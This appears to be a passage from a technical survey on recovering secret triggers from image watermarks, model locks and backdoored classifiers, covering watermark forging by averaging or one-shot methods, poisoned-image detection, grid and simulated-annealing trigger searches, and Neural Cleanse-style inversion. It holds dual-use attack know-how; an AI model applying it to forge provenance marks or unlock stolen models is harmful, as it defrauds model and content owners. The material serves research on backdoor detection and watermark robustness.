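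Forging a watermark is better evidence that someone has recovered it than removing one, because a detector can also fail when the picture is damaged. Forging is also closer to what a thief does with a trigger. Yang and colleagues tried to forge Tree-Ring, a watermark that hides a ring-shaped pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model makes a picture. The detector runs the generator backwards and looks for the ring. The researchers found that the mark leaves faint ripples that are nearly the same in every image, so averaging can extract them, even though the mark had seemed to be part of the picture's content. When they added the averaged ripples to unmarked pictures, the detector accepted all of them, even when the ripples came from only five images. The five-image forgeries were still a little further from the reference ring than genuine marks were, but with 500 images the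 two groups overlapped and no threshold could separate them.

An owner can make averaging harder by using several patterns. When the searcher's collection contained three different Tree-Ring marks, the detector's score after the attack rose from below 0.2 to above 0.7. But using several marks helped the attack on DwtDctSvd in the unpaired setting, where mixing more than four pushed the detector's accuracy below 0.1. Yang and colleagues couldn't explain why, and they regard multiple patterns as a stopgap.

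For audio, subtracting the averaged pattern lowered AudioSeal's detection accuracy from 1.0 to about 0.75 but made WavMark's hidden message easier to read.

### Recovering a pattern from a handful of images

Averaging needs many images because it doesn't use any knowledge of what photographs normally look like. A searcher who trains a network to separate the trigger pattern from the picture can recover the trigger from far fewer.

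Bartolucci, Masi and Lisanti (2024), in *Perturb, Attend, Detect and Localize (PADL)*, did this to MaLP, a scheme that protects photographs against tampering. MaLP adds one of a small set of fixed perturbations to a photograph before publication, and later checks whether it is still intact. The attackers had between 4 and 64 protected face photographs, some unprotected faces, and no access to MaLP's detector. They trained a small extractor network $E$ together with an estimate $\Delta$ of the perturbation, by minimising

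$$1 - \cos\big(\Delta,\, E(x')\big) + \lVert E(x)\rVert + \lVert \Delta \rVert.$$

The first term makes the extractor extract the same pattern $\Delta$ from every protected image $x'$. The second makes it extract nothing from unprotected images $x$, so it can't use features common to all faces. The third keeps the pattern faint.

When Bartolucci and colleagues added the recovered perturbation to new faces, MaLP's detector accepted about 98% of them as protected, even when the attack had used only four images. That figure overstates how exact the recovery was, because they also found that the detector accepts photographs with ordinary random noise added. A better measure is the cosine similarity between the recovered and true perturbations, where 1 is a perfect match in shape and 0 means no relation. It averaged 0.76, so the attack had clearly found the pattern, though not perfectly.

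Later work needed only one watermarked image. Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, trained a network to score natural photographs higher than copies with artificial waves, lines or noise added, without using any real watermarks. They then adjusted the pixels of a watermarked image to raise its score, which removed whatever looked unnatural. They took the difference between the image before and after as their estimate of the watermark and added it to other pictures.

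They compared this with averaging 100 images, testing both methods on four watermarks. The figures are the share of the hidden message that the detector read correctly from the forgeries. Guessing would give 50%.

| Watermark | Averaging 100 images | One image |
|---|---|---|
| CIN | 100% | 100% |
| MBRS | 91% | 83% |
| Video Seal | 59% | 83% |
| TrustMark | 61% | 61% |

Averaging worked well on CIN and MBRS, whose patterns hardly depend on the picture. The attack by Souček and colleagues worked better than averaging on Video Seal, whose pattern varies with the picture. Neither attack worked well on TrustMark.

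Attacks that use only one image also work on some watermarks hidden in a generator's starting noise. *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* (2025) found that forging a watermark was generally easier than removing one, particularly for Gaussian Shading and two other schemes.

*Robust Watermarks Leak* (2025) reports that watermarks trained to survive compression and similar damage do so by covering more of the image or strengthening the signal. A network that extracts visual features then picks up similar traces in different marked images. A trigger that has to survive a phone camera or a website's compression probably leaves such traces too.

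### Finding the poisoned images in a mixed set

The attacks so far start from images that the searcher knows were edited. In a poisoned training set, the triggered images may be 1% of the total and carry no special label, so averaging all the images would make the pattern too faint to see.

If the attacker added triggered copies of images and left the originals in place, a search for near-identical images with different labels finds both, giving the searcher a paired leak. Otherwise, the usual approach is to train a classifier on the suspect data and examine what it has learned.

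*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) describes a method that finds the poisoned images and estimates the trigger pattern together, without any images known to be clean. Suppose an attacker adds a faint pattern to photographs of cats and labels them "ship". A classifier trained on these images labels an ordinary cat "ship" when the pattern is added. Subtracting the pattern from a poisoned "ship" makes the classifier label it "cat", but subtracting it from a real ship does not change its label.

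The method tries every ordered pair of classes. For a possible source class $s$ and target class $t$, it searches for a pattern $v$ that increases

$$J(v) = \underset{x \in D_t}{\text{mean}}\, \log\big(1 - p_t(x - v)\big) + \underset{x \in D_s}{\text{mean}}\, \log p_t(x + v).$$

Here $D_s$ and $D_t$ are the images with those labels, and $p_t$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $t$. The first term is high if removing the pattern makes the classifier give images labeled $t$ a low probability of being $t$. The second is high if adding the pattern makes it classify images from class $s$ as $t$. The search starts with no pattern and takes small steps until the classifier assigns 95% of class $s$ to class $t$. This takes a large change to the images for most pairs of classes, but only a faint one for the poisoned pair, so a statistical test can identify the unusually small pattern.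 The method then subtracts that pattern from every image labeled $t$ and flags those the classifier now assigns to another class.

Xiang and colleagues made 18 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, using six faint patterns and one, three or nine source classes. Each version contained 500 to 600 poisoned images. With both networks they tried, the method detected every attack and identified the right target class, and it raised one false alarm on clean data. It found between 83% and 100% of the poisoned images. Removing the flagged images and retraining reduced the attack success rate from at least 86% to at most 4.9%.

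The flagged images include some clean ones. In one run, the method flagged about 474 of the 500 poisoned images and 8.4% of the clean images in the target class, or 420 of the 5,000 training images CIFAR-10 has per class. A searcher who averaged all the flagged images would get the pattern at roughly half strength.

The search also estimates the pattern itself, and Xiang and colleagues report a squared error of only $2 \times 10^{-5}$ per pixel for one pattern. With full brightness set to 1, that is an error of about one grey level. The pattern never exceeded two grey levels, so the match was less close than the figure suggests. For another pattern, which changed a few separate pixels, the search recovered only the topmost pixel, which Xiang and colleagues say was the only part the classifier had learned.

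Newer detectors are better at separating poisoned images from clean ones but don't estimate the trigger pattern. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a classifier trained on the suspect data and 30 clean images per class. It records the classifier's internal activations for each suspect image, then approximates them with a weighted average of the activations for clean images of the same class. Each suspect image gets its own weights, so an unusual but harmless photograph can still have a good match. Subtracting the weighted average leaves a residual. The residuals of poisoned images tend to point in the same direction, because the trigger affects the classifier in a similar way each time.

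SCR looks for a class with an abnormally strong shared direction and measures how far each image in that class lies along it. It uses the clean images to set the threshold for flagging an image as poisoned. Across twelve attacks and three image collections, with 1% or 5% of the data poisoned in most cases, it found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. It assumes the attack has a single target class.

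An earlier detector, from *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023), compares how the classifier's score for each image's label responds to small changes in the classifier's internal activations. It also worked when poisoned images were very rare, finding about 90% of them for most attacks when they made up 0.5% of the data. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses the fact that networks usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones. It strengthens the backdoor by training a model on the examples with the lowest loss and making it unlearn the rest. The resulting model can then pick out the remaining poisoned images.

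Several of the attacks in these tests used either warps or triggers that differ from image to image. A searcher may therefore find the poisoned images but be unable to read the trigger by averaging them.

### Triggers that change with the image

An owner or attacker can defeat averaging by making the trigger depend on the picture. With HiDDeN, the average difference between marked and unmarked copies shrank towards zero as Yang, Ci and colleagues added more pairs, leaving no pattern to subtract. Bartolucci and colleagues designed PADL to give each photograph a different perturbation. The attack that worked on 98% of images against MaLP worked on less than 3% against PADL. When they adapted the attack to look for a varied set of perturbations instead of a single one, it succeeded less than 1% of the time.

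Warps, filters and prompted edits vary with the picture. The average of many warped photographs looks much like the average of ordinary ones. The average of many filtered photographs shows an overall change in colour but not the rule behind it. This supports ModelLock's argument that a varying edit is safer than a fixed noise pattern, at least against averaging.

But a varying trigger gives little protection if the verifier accepts a trigger copied from another picture. Video Seal fits its watermark to each image, but its detector largely ignores the image, so Souček and colleagues could move a mark from one picture to another. TrustMark was harder to forge, they suggest, because its detector also depends on the image. They recommend training detectors to reject marks copied from other pictures. *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* suggests hiding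 a message that describes the picture's contents, so that a copied mark would not match the new picture.

Backdoored models can also be trained to ignore wrong triggers, as Nguyen and Tran did with wrong warps. ModelLock's training set contains only correctly edited images and plain ones, so the network is never trained to reject a wrong edit. That may be one reason so many wrong prompts unlocked it.

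A searcher who also has the model can use it to help recover a trigger that varies with the picture. *BEAGLE* (2023), a method for investigating attacks, splits each triggered image into a clean image and a trigger, then puts the trigger on other clean images. It adjusts the split until the trigger activates the backdoor on those images and the cleaned image no longer activates it. This worked on Nguyen and Tran's warps as well as on patterns that stay in one place.

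### Learning to imitate the edit

A searcher can also train a network to add the trigger to images without working out the rule or the secret behind it. This requires examples, ideally a large leak that pairs clean images with their triggered versions.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding Visual Information via Obfuscating Adversarial Perturbations*, tested an attack of this kind on their own scheme for storing face photographs. The scheme alters each photograph so that a person sees only noise but a face-recognition model still recognises the face. The owner can restore the photograph with a private network that serves as the key. For the test, they protected a gallery of 12,878 photographs with one key, assumed that an attacker had every original and its protected version, and trained a new network on these pairs to restore the originals. The network could restore new photographs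 protected with the same key, but not with other keys.

A thief who wants to use a trigger needs the opposite, a network that turns ordinary images into edited ones. The thief can train it on the same pairs by swapping the inputs and outputs. Su and colleagues did not try this, but according to Souček and colleagues, other researchers have used pairs to train networks that copy a watermark.

Without pairs, the results are less reliable. Souček and colleagues retested Warfare, an attack that learns to add a watermark from 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked images. For each watermark, they trained it for six days on eight graphics cards. Its forgeries carried 93% of the message correctly for CIN and 74% for Video Seal, but for MBRS the accuracy was no better than chance.

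Imitation could be a serious threat to ModelLock, because a thief who can reproduce the edit doesn't need the prompt. If the owner's photographs came from a public collection, the thief can download the originals and pair them with the edited images. Even without pairs, the thief could train LoRA weights on the edited images so that a public generator produces the same style. The imitation would not have to be perfect, since prompts only roughly like the right one unlocked much of the model's accuracy.

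Su and colleagues recommend changing keys often, so that pairs leaked under one key are useless against the next. This is practical for their scheme because it doesn't change the face-recognition model. A model lock builds its trigger into the weights, so its owner would have to retrain the model for every new key, and any copy already stolen would still unlock with the old key.

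## If the trigger type is known, how does grid search find the rest?

Some triggers have so few possible settings that a searcher who knows the type can try them all. Gao and colleagues gave this as a reason not to lock a model with a filter or a warp, though they did not run the search. They were right about filters, and the same search finds a sinusoidal trigger in seconds. A warp has too many possible patterns to try them all, but a search that uses failed attempts to choose what to try next can still find one that works.

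### The search in steps

1. Fix the trigger type and write down its formula.
2. List the values that each parameter could take.
3. Make a candidate trigger from every combination of values, and apply each candidate to the same few images.
4. Score each candidate.
5. Keep the best one, list finer values around it, and repeat.

A searcher who is unsure of the type can run the search once for each type. The numbers of tries add rather than multiply, so a type with 300 settings and another with 40,000 take 40,300 tries together.

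The scoring test in step 4 depends on what has leaked. For a locked model, the score is the model's accuracy on a few labeled images. For an attacker's backdoor, it is the share of images that the model puts in one class. The searcher doesn't need to know the target label beforehand, because the right trigger will make the model assign nearly every image that label.

### A worked example

Suppose an owner locks a model with a sinusoid. The searcher lists 8 strengths, 20 frequencies and 2 stripe directions, for a total of $8 \times 20 \times 2 = 320$ settings, or 8.3 bits. Testing each setting on 20 labeled photographs takes 6,400 model runs. Nguyen and Tran measured about 19 millionths of a second per image for their CIFAR-10 network on a consumer graphics card, so a network of that size would finish the runs in about an eighth of a second. A larger network that handles 1,000 images a second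 would need 6.4 seconds.

Say that the model is right on 5% of ordinary photographs and on 92% of those with the correct trigger, which is close to ModelLock's averages. A wrong setting then gets about 1 photograph in 20 right, and the true setting gets about 18. The chance that a particular wrong setting gets 10 or more right is

$$\sum_{k=10}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.05^{k}\;0.95^{20-k} \approx 1.1\times 10^{-8},$$

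or about 1 in 100 million. Even with 319 wrong settings in the grid, the chance that any of them reaches 10 is only about 1 in 280,000.

The searcher could use fewer runs by testing every setting on five photographs and dropping those that get fewer than three right. This takes 1,600 runs. About one wrong setting in 860 would remain, and the searcher would drop the true setting about once in 220 searches.

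A weaker lock takes more photographs to open because wrong settings also score fairly well. For example, one network locked with ModelLock still scored 48.52% on unedited pet photographs. A model locked that weakly would get about 10 of 20 photographs right with any wrong setting. In a grid of 320 settings, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one wrong setting got 17 or more right, close to the 19 expected from the true setting. The searcher would have to retest the top few settings on more photographs.

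These figures assume that a wrong setting works no better than no trigger. In practice, settings close to the true one often work partially, which makes the search easier.

### Scoring candidates without the model

A searcher who has the leaked, edited images but no model can check which candidate trigger best explains them. If the trigger is a filter, the searcher applies each popular filter to ordinary photographs of the same kind and compares the resulting colours with the colours in the leaked ones.

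For a sinusoid, the searcher can start from the average edited image minus the average clean one. This difference $d$ contains the stripes and some leftover noise. For an image with $h$ rows and $w$ columns, the strength of the vertical stripes at frequency $f$ is about

$$\hat{\Delta}(f) = \frac{2}{hw}\sum_{i,j} d(i,j)\,\sin(2\pi j f/w).$$

Two waves with different whole-number frequencies cancel out when multiplied together and summed across the image, so the result is near zero for a wrong frequency and near the true strength for the right one. The searcher doesn't have to guess the strength, so 40 calculations replace the 320 candidates.

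Some triggers are easier to find in frequencies than in pixels. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, called frequencies, each with its own intensity. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 frequencies in each colour channel. Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, set the same three frequencies to fixed intensities in every poisoned image. They preferred frequencies whose intensity normally varies a lot between photographs, so the trigger changes the pixels differently in each image. This hides it from defences that look for a repeated pixel pattern.

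A searcher can find this trigger because its intensities are fixed. At each of the three secret frequencies, all the edited images have the same intensity, apart from rounding and clipping, whereas ordinary photographs differ widely. The searcher can measure the spread at each of the 1,024 frequencies, pick out those where it is almost zero, and average the intensities there to recover the secret values. None of the four defences that Yue and colleagues tested checks for this.

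A statistical test detects only the kinds of traces it was designed to detect. Many older triggers leave strong high-frequency traces, but *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) describes a smooth trigger that leaves none, so a searcher who scored candidates by those traces would miss it. The smooth trigger reached an attack success rate of around 95% within a single pass through the training data.

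### How many settings are there?

The table counts only the parameters. It assumes that the searcher already knows the picture used as an overlay or patch.

| What is secret | Settings | Bits | Model runs, 20 images each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of five popular filters | 5 | 2.3 | 100 |
| Blending ratio, in steps of 0.01 | 100 | 6.6 | 2,000 |
| Sinusoid's strength, frequency and direction | 320 | 8.3 | 6,400 |
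| One frequency in a 32-by-32 image | 1,024 | 10.0 | 20,480 |
| Three frequencies from a shortlist of 50 | 19,600 | 14.3 | 392,000 |
| Position of a 20-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image | 42,025 | 15.4 | 840,500 |
| Any three frequencies in a 32-by-32 image | 178 million | 27.4 | 3.6 billion |

The patch fits in 205 places across and 205 down, which gives 42,025 positions. Trying them all at 1,000 images a second takes 14 minutes. Trying every set of three frequencies takes 41 days on one machine, or less than a day on 50.

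The shortlist of 50 frequencies comes from Yue and colleagues. Their method ranks frequencies by how well they survive image filters, keeps the top 50, and picks the few whose intensities vary most across the images of the target class. Anyone with the same images can run this public method and get the same frequencies, so choosing frequencies this way adds almost nothing to the key.

An unknown 20-by-20 colour patch has 1,200 pixel values with 256 levels each, or 9,600 bits, which is far too many possibilities for a grid search. The searcher has to copy the pattern from a leaked image or use a guided search.

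Even the counts in the table overstate the number of usable triggers, because many settings make poor ones. Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored models, poisoning between 0.5% and 2% of the training images. Most of the models used square patches in three sizes, five positions and up to three colours. Patch size mattered more than the amount of poisoned data. In one test on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the attack success rate from 40% to more than 90%.

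The best position for a patch depended on the images. On digits and CIFAR-10, small patches worked worse in the middle than in the corners. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, patches worked in the middle and mostly failed in the corners. However, black patches did badly in the corners of digit images because the background there is already black.

Abad and colleagues used the same patch in training and testing, so their results show which settings an attacker can choose but not how closely a searcher must match them. A searcher can start with the sizes, positions and colours they tested, which make only 45 combinations (5.5 bits), and try the bottom right corner first, because many published attacks put the patch there.

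An attacker who wants a trigger that is both faint and resistant to blurring also has few frequencies to choose from. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021) tested nine frequencies and found that medium and high ones worked. When Yue and colleagues used three very high frequencies, the attack success rate was 97.15%, but blurring the images cut it to 4.32%. With their own choice of frequencies, it was still 86.12% after blurring. Lower frequencies were harder for the network to learn and needed higher intensities, which made the trigger easier to see.

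### Near misses make the search shorter

A searcher doesn't need the exact secret if other settings also work. If $m$ of the $N$ possible settings activate the backdoor, the key space is effectively

$$\log_2 \frac{N}{m} \text{ bits}.$$

Suppose the model still responds when the 20-pixel patch is one pixel off in any direction. Nine positions then work, and the key space falls from 15.4 bits to 12.2. The searcher can try 4,761 positions, spaced three pixels apart, and then check the neighbours of the best one.

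Published models vary in how closely a guessed trigger must match the real one. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. The attack was therefore fairly sensitive to position, but a success rate of, say, 30% is still easy to notice when an ordinary image would almost never get the attacker's chosen label. A searcher who saw that rate could infer that the true position is nearby.

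The same model tolerated much more variation in brightness. Making the grey pixels darker sharply reduced the success rate, but making them brighter had no effect. A searcher could skip the middle values and try white first.

Sinusoids seem to tolerate such errors too. Barni and colleagues trained their traffic-sign classifier with stripes of strength 20, and often needed much stronger stripes to change its answer. Against such a model, a searcher could try one high strength instead of eight, which reduces the 320 settings to 40, or 5.3 bits. This may work less well on a lock, because very strong stripes could hide the object the model has to recognise.

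Choosing an unusual frequency such as 6.37 doesn't help the owner much either. If two waves start in step and their frequencies differ by $\delta$, the correlation between them is about

$$\frac{\sin(2\pi\delta)}{2\pi\delta}.$$

A grid with steps of 0.25 always contains a frequency within 0.125 of the secret one, and at that distance the correlation is still 0.90. The model would probably accept a match that close. Covering every frequency in the range, instead of only whole numbers, therefore takes about four times as many candidates, which adds 2 bits.

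A trigger that has to work in the physical world is easier to guess. A camera changes a patch's apparent size, angle and position, so Li and colleagues suggest applying random changes to the poisoned images during training. Without such training, flipping each image before classification cut the attack's success rate on one model from 100% to 1.1%. The training makes the model respond to many versions of the trigger, and a searcher has to find only one of them.

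### Guided search when the grid is too large

When a full grid is too large, the searcher can use near misses to decide what to try next. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, developed a search of this kind for someone who buys a model and wants to check it for backdoors. The buyer can run the model and see its confidence in each class, but needs no access to the weights. (With the weights, a searcher can also calculate which small changes would raise the score.)

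The search uses simulated annealing. It starts from a random trigger and makes a small random change at each step, such as moving a patch or altering one of its pixels. It keeps any change that raises the score, and keeps a change that lowers the score with a probability that starts near 1 and falls towards 0. Accepting worse triggers early on lets the search escape from triggers that are better than their neighbours but far from the best.

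The attack success rate makes a poor score for this purpose. With 32 test images, it can move only in steps of 1/32, and most small improvements to a trigger don't change any image's label. Popovic and colleagues replaced it with a smooth version. For each image $x$ with the candidate trigger added, let $\delta(x)$ be the model's confidence in the target class minus its highest confidence in any other class. The score over $b$ images is

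$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}}.$$

Each image contributes more than 0.5 if the target class is ahead and less than 0.5 if it is behind. The score therefore rises as the target class catches up, even before any label changes. The constant $\lambda$ sets how sharply it rises, and if $\lambda$ is very large, the score becomes a count of successes again.

The search uses 32 clean images and 10,000 steps for each possible target class. For patches, this took about 66 seconds per class on a CIFAR-10 network with one data-centre graphics card, or 11 minutes for all ten classes. The search covers the patch's pattern, size, shape and position, which together have far more combinations than any grid could test.

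Popovic and colleagues tested the search on networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. It did better than all 39 entries at detecting backdoors, naming the target label and reconstructing the trigger. It detected blended overlays perfectly. It also detected patches perfectly on three of the four image collections, but on handwritten digits its AUROC fell to 0.9. Some of the competition's patches measured 10 by 10 pixels on a 28-by-28 image, which is large enough to change which digit the image shows. When the search could use patches that large, it also found "triggers" in clean networks.

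The method also did worse on some backdoors that affect only one class of image. Among traffic-sign networks with a filter trigger, it detected 74% when the trigger worked on only one class, compared with 96% when the trigger worked on every class.

Popovic and colleagues note that their search may also find an owner's watermark, since a model with a watermark trigger behaves just like one with a backdoor. They did not test model locks. A thief could adapt the method by scoring the model's confidence in the correct label instead of in a target class, if partly correct triggers restore some of the model's accuracy.

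### Does a warp resist the search?

Of the trigger types with a public formula, the warp looks like the best candidate for a secret trigger because its shifts are random. Nguyen and Tran trained eight CIFAR-10 models, each with a different random warp, and the attack success rates were nearly identical, averaging 99.40%. An owner can therefore use whatever warp the random numbers produce.

The number of shifts depends on the grid. Nguyen and Tran used a 4-by-4 grid, which has 32 random numbers. Trying just ten values for each would give $10^{32}$ combinations, or 106 bits. The 32-by-32 grid in ModelLock's warp test has 2,048 random numbers. An owner who wants an invisible warp can't use a grid that fine, because Nguyen and Tran found that the distortion is almost invisible only when the grid is smaller than 6 by 6 and the strength is below 0.75.

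Trying all $10^{32}$ warps is impossible, so Popovic and colleagues used simulated annealing, and 1,000 steps were enough. They ran it on grids from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6, which have between 18 and 72 numbers. They also tested LIRA, an attack in which a trained network adds faint noise that differs from image to image. For LIRA, they searched for a single noise pattern to use on every image. The table gives the average score of the best trigger found, from 0 to 100, for backdoors with one target label.

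| Images | Clean, searched for warps | Backdoored with a warp | Clean, searched for noise | Backdoored with LIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.8 | 99.9 | 15.8 | 75.0 |
| Traffic signs | 46.9 | 99.8 | 10.2 | 93.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 48.1 | 99.9 | 16.0 | 98.6 |

The search found a warp that worked almost perfectly on every image dataset, in less than 20 seconds per class. This seems to contradict Nguyen and Tran's finding that their models ignored wrong warps. Their training used wrong warps made by adding a separate random shift at every pixel of the secret warp, which made them rough. The models learned to reject these rough warps, but they may not have learned to reject other smooth ones, because the training data contained none with their true labels. A smooth warp that partly resembles the secret one may therefore still raise the score and guide the search.

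The results for LIRA show that a searcher may not need the secret trigger. LIRA's real trigger varies with the image, but one fixed pattern often had the same effect. Popovic and colleagues describe such patterns as by-products of training.

A warp on a 32-by-32 grid would be harder to find because the search would have to adjust 2,048 numbers. Popovic and colleagues did not try grids larger than 6 by 6. But the 32-by-32 warp made a weak lock in Gao and colleagues' test.

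Someone who has both an original image and its leaked, warped copy can recover the warp without the model. Knowing that the grid is 4 by 4 makes this easier, because they have to fit only 32 numbers instead of a separate shift for every pixel. They can score each candidate warp by applying it to the original and measuring how far the result is from the leaked copy. Without such pairs, image statistics are little help.

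### When the key is too large to guess

An exact trigger with enough settings would defeat both kinds of search. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) built one by putting the backdoor in the compiler, the program that translates a finished model into code a computer can run. ImpNet uses no poisoned data and doesn't change the weights. The compiler adds a few instructions that check each input for an exact pattern and, if they find it, replace the model's answer.

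Clifford and colleagues measure a trigger's entropy as the number of correct yes-or-no guesses that someone who already knows the trigger's style would need to work it out. This number is the size of the key space in bits.

Clifford and colleagues' text trigger uses the spacing between repeated uses of the word "and". Their example has seven gaps, each 1 to 9 words long, so there are $9^7$ possible keys, or about 4.8 million (22 bits). The secret sequence never occurs in Wikipedia, so nobody is likely to trigger the backdoor by accident. They say that 22 bits is enough to stop "a casual defender", but a determined one could try every sequence in 80 minutes at 1,000 texts a second.

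A searcher could go faster still, because the trigger works wherever it starts in the text. A 500-word text has room for about 80 uses of "and", and each run of seven consecutive gaps between them can be a different sequence. A searcher can therefore use one text to test about 75 sequences, so about 64,000 texts would cover every possible sequence.

The image trigger is much larger, covering a 10-by-10 area in three colour channels. Each of the 300 values either equals a reference level or differs from it by one step, which gives 300 bits, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible patterns. Testing many positions in one image hardly helps, because a 224-by-224-pixel image has 46,225 places for a 10-by-10 area, which saves fewer than 16 of the 300 bits. Simulated annealing doesn't help either, because a pattern with 299 of the 300 values right has no more effect than a random one, so nothing guides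 the search towards the right pattern.

A trigger learned from poisoned data rarely gives this much protection, even if its pattern nominally has thousands of bits, because a trained network, unlike ImpNet's added instructions, usually responds somewhat to a pattern that is nearly right.

But 300 bits don't protect the trigger from someone who has seen it used. The check depends only on the pixels inside the 10-by-10 area, so copying that area onto another picture activates the backdoor there too. If the pattern is too faint to see, a searcher with the model and one triggered image can find it by covering one small square of the image at a time and noting when the backdoor stops working. With 10-by-10 squares, a 224-by-224 image takes about 500 tests. The leaked image must be an exact copy, because JPEG compression can change enough pixel values to destroy the trigger.

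## If only the model leaks, can the trigger still be found?

Someone who has a backdoored model's weights, but no poisoned data, can often find a trigger that works, though it may look quite different from the one the attacker or owner chose. The usual method is trigger inversion, which starts from an arbitrary change to the input and adjusts it until the backdoor behaviour appears. Popovic and colleagues did this by trial and error, because they assumed that the searcher could only run the model. Having the weights makes the search more efficient, because the searcher can calculate the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, for every pixel at once.

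### Finding the smallest trigger for each label

Most inversion methods build on *Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang, Yao and colleagues. The searcher has the model and some correctly labeled clean images, but doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor or which label it would target. For each label, the searcher looks for the smallest change to the images that makes the model give that label, then compares the changes. An unusually small one is the clue to a backdoor, as in Xiang and colleagues' search for poisoned images.

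Each candidate trigger has a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$, which turn an image $x$ into $x'$ by the formula for a patch. Here, though, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1 at each pixel, so the search can adjust it gradually. For a candidate target label $t$, the search minimises

$$\sum_{x}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),\,t\big) + \lambda\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}.$$

The first term falls as the model $f$ becomes more likely to output $t$. The second penalizes the trigger's size. Without it, a search for a stop-sign backdoor could paste a picture of a stop sign over every photograph, which would fool any model. The search adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it runs to keep the trigger as small as possible while it still works on more than 99% of the images.

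After repeating this for every label, the searcher has one candidate trigger per label and compares their sizes. If $s_t$ is the size for label $t$, its anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_t - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. A label counts as backdoored if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

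Suppose the triggers for ten labels are 12, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110 pixels in size. The median is 82.5 and the MAD is 12.5. The smallest trigger has an index of $70.5/(1.4826\times 12.5)$, or 3.8, and the next smallest has an index of 1.2. The searcher would conclude that the first label has a backdoor.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. Each had a label with an index above 3, and no label in the matching clean models reached 2. The test was less precise at identifying the backdoored label. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others.

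Searching that model took 5.2 hours, or about 15 seconds per person. Dropping unpromising labels early cut the time to 1.3 hours. Newer methods still often search label by label. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which checks models that match images to text, runs a separate search for each possible target class. *InverTune* (2025) works on the same kind of model, uses a mask and a pattern much as Neural Cleanse does, and typically needs a few hundred steps.

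Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in their programme's contests, especially as the models grew larger, though it takes a lot of computation. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that inversion-based methods won nine of eleven rounds.

### A working trigger, but often a different one

Every trigger that Neural Cleanse recovered worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the originals. How closely they resembled the originals depended on how the attacker had made the backdoor. Four of the models had learned a white square in the corner from ordinary poisoned data, and the search found a mark in the same corner each time. The mark was smaller than the real trigger, covering 12 pixels instead of 16 on digits and 171 instead of 576 on one set of faces. On colour images, it also contained many pixels that weren't white.

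The other two backdoors used triggers that the attackers had designed to excite particular neurons. The recovered versions of these triggers were in the wrong place and between a sixth and an eleventh of the original size. Wang, Yao and colleagues give two reasons for such differences: the model may never have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and the size penalty removes any pixels the backdoor works without.

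For a long time, this mismatch didn't worry researchers much. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that they cared more about detecting the backdoored class, partly because even a trigger unlike the original could help repair the model.

The search can also stop at a poor trigger because it multiplies the mask by the pattern. Where the mask is close to 0, changing the pattern has almost no effect on the image, so the gradient gives the search little reason to improve it. Where the pattern happens to match the photograph, changing the mask has no effect either. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, removed the mask and gave every pixel value two variables, one for brightening and one for darkening:

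$$x' = \text{clip}\Big(x + \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b^{+}+1\big) - \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b^{-}+1\big)\Big).$$

The tanh function is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so each variable tends to settle at a value that either leaves the pixel unchanged or changes it as much as possible. This avoids the many faint changes that Neural Cleanse leaves across the image.

In a test on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with no planted backdoor, Neural Cleanse changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels to make the model classify planes as dogs, and it succeeded on 66% of images. The new method changed 39 pixels and succeeded on 83%. On a normally trained ImageNet model, the new method found an 822-pixel pattern that made the model classify 70% of loggerhead turtles as kangaroos.

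Inversion can find triggers that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and explain that they arise when a model learns an accidental shortcut, such as relying on grass to recognise cows. An investigator could mistake one for evidence of an attack. An outsider who only wants to control the model's answers could use one just like a planted trigger.

### When the search assumes the wrong trigger type

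A fixed mask and pattern can describe a patch, a blended overlay or a sinusoid. They can't describe a warp or a filter, because these change each photograph differently. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, let the search look for a fixed pattern in some other representation of the image:

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot p\big).$$

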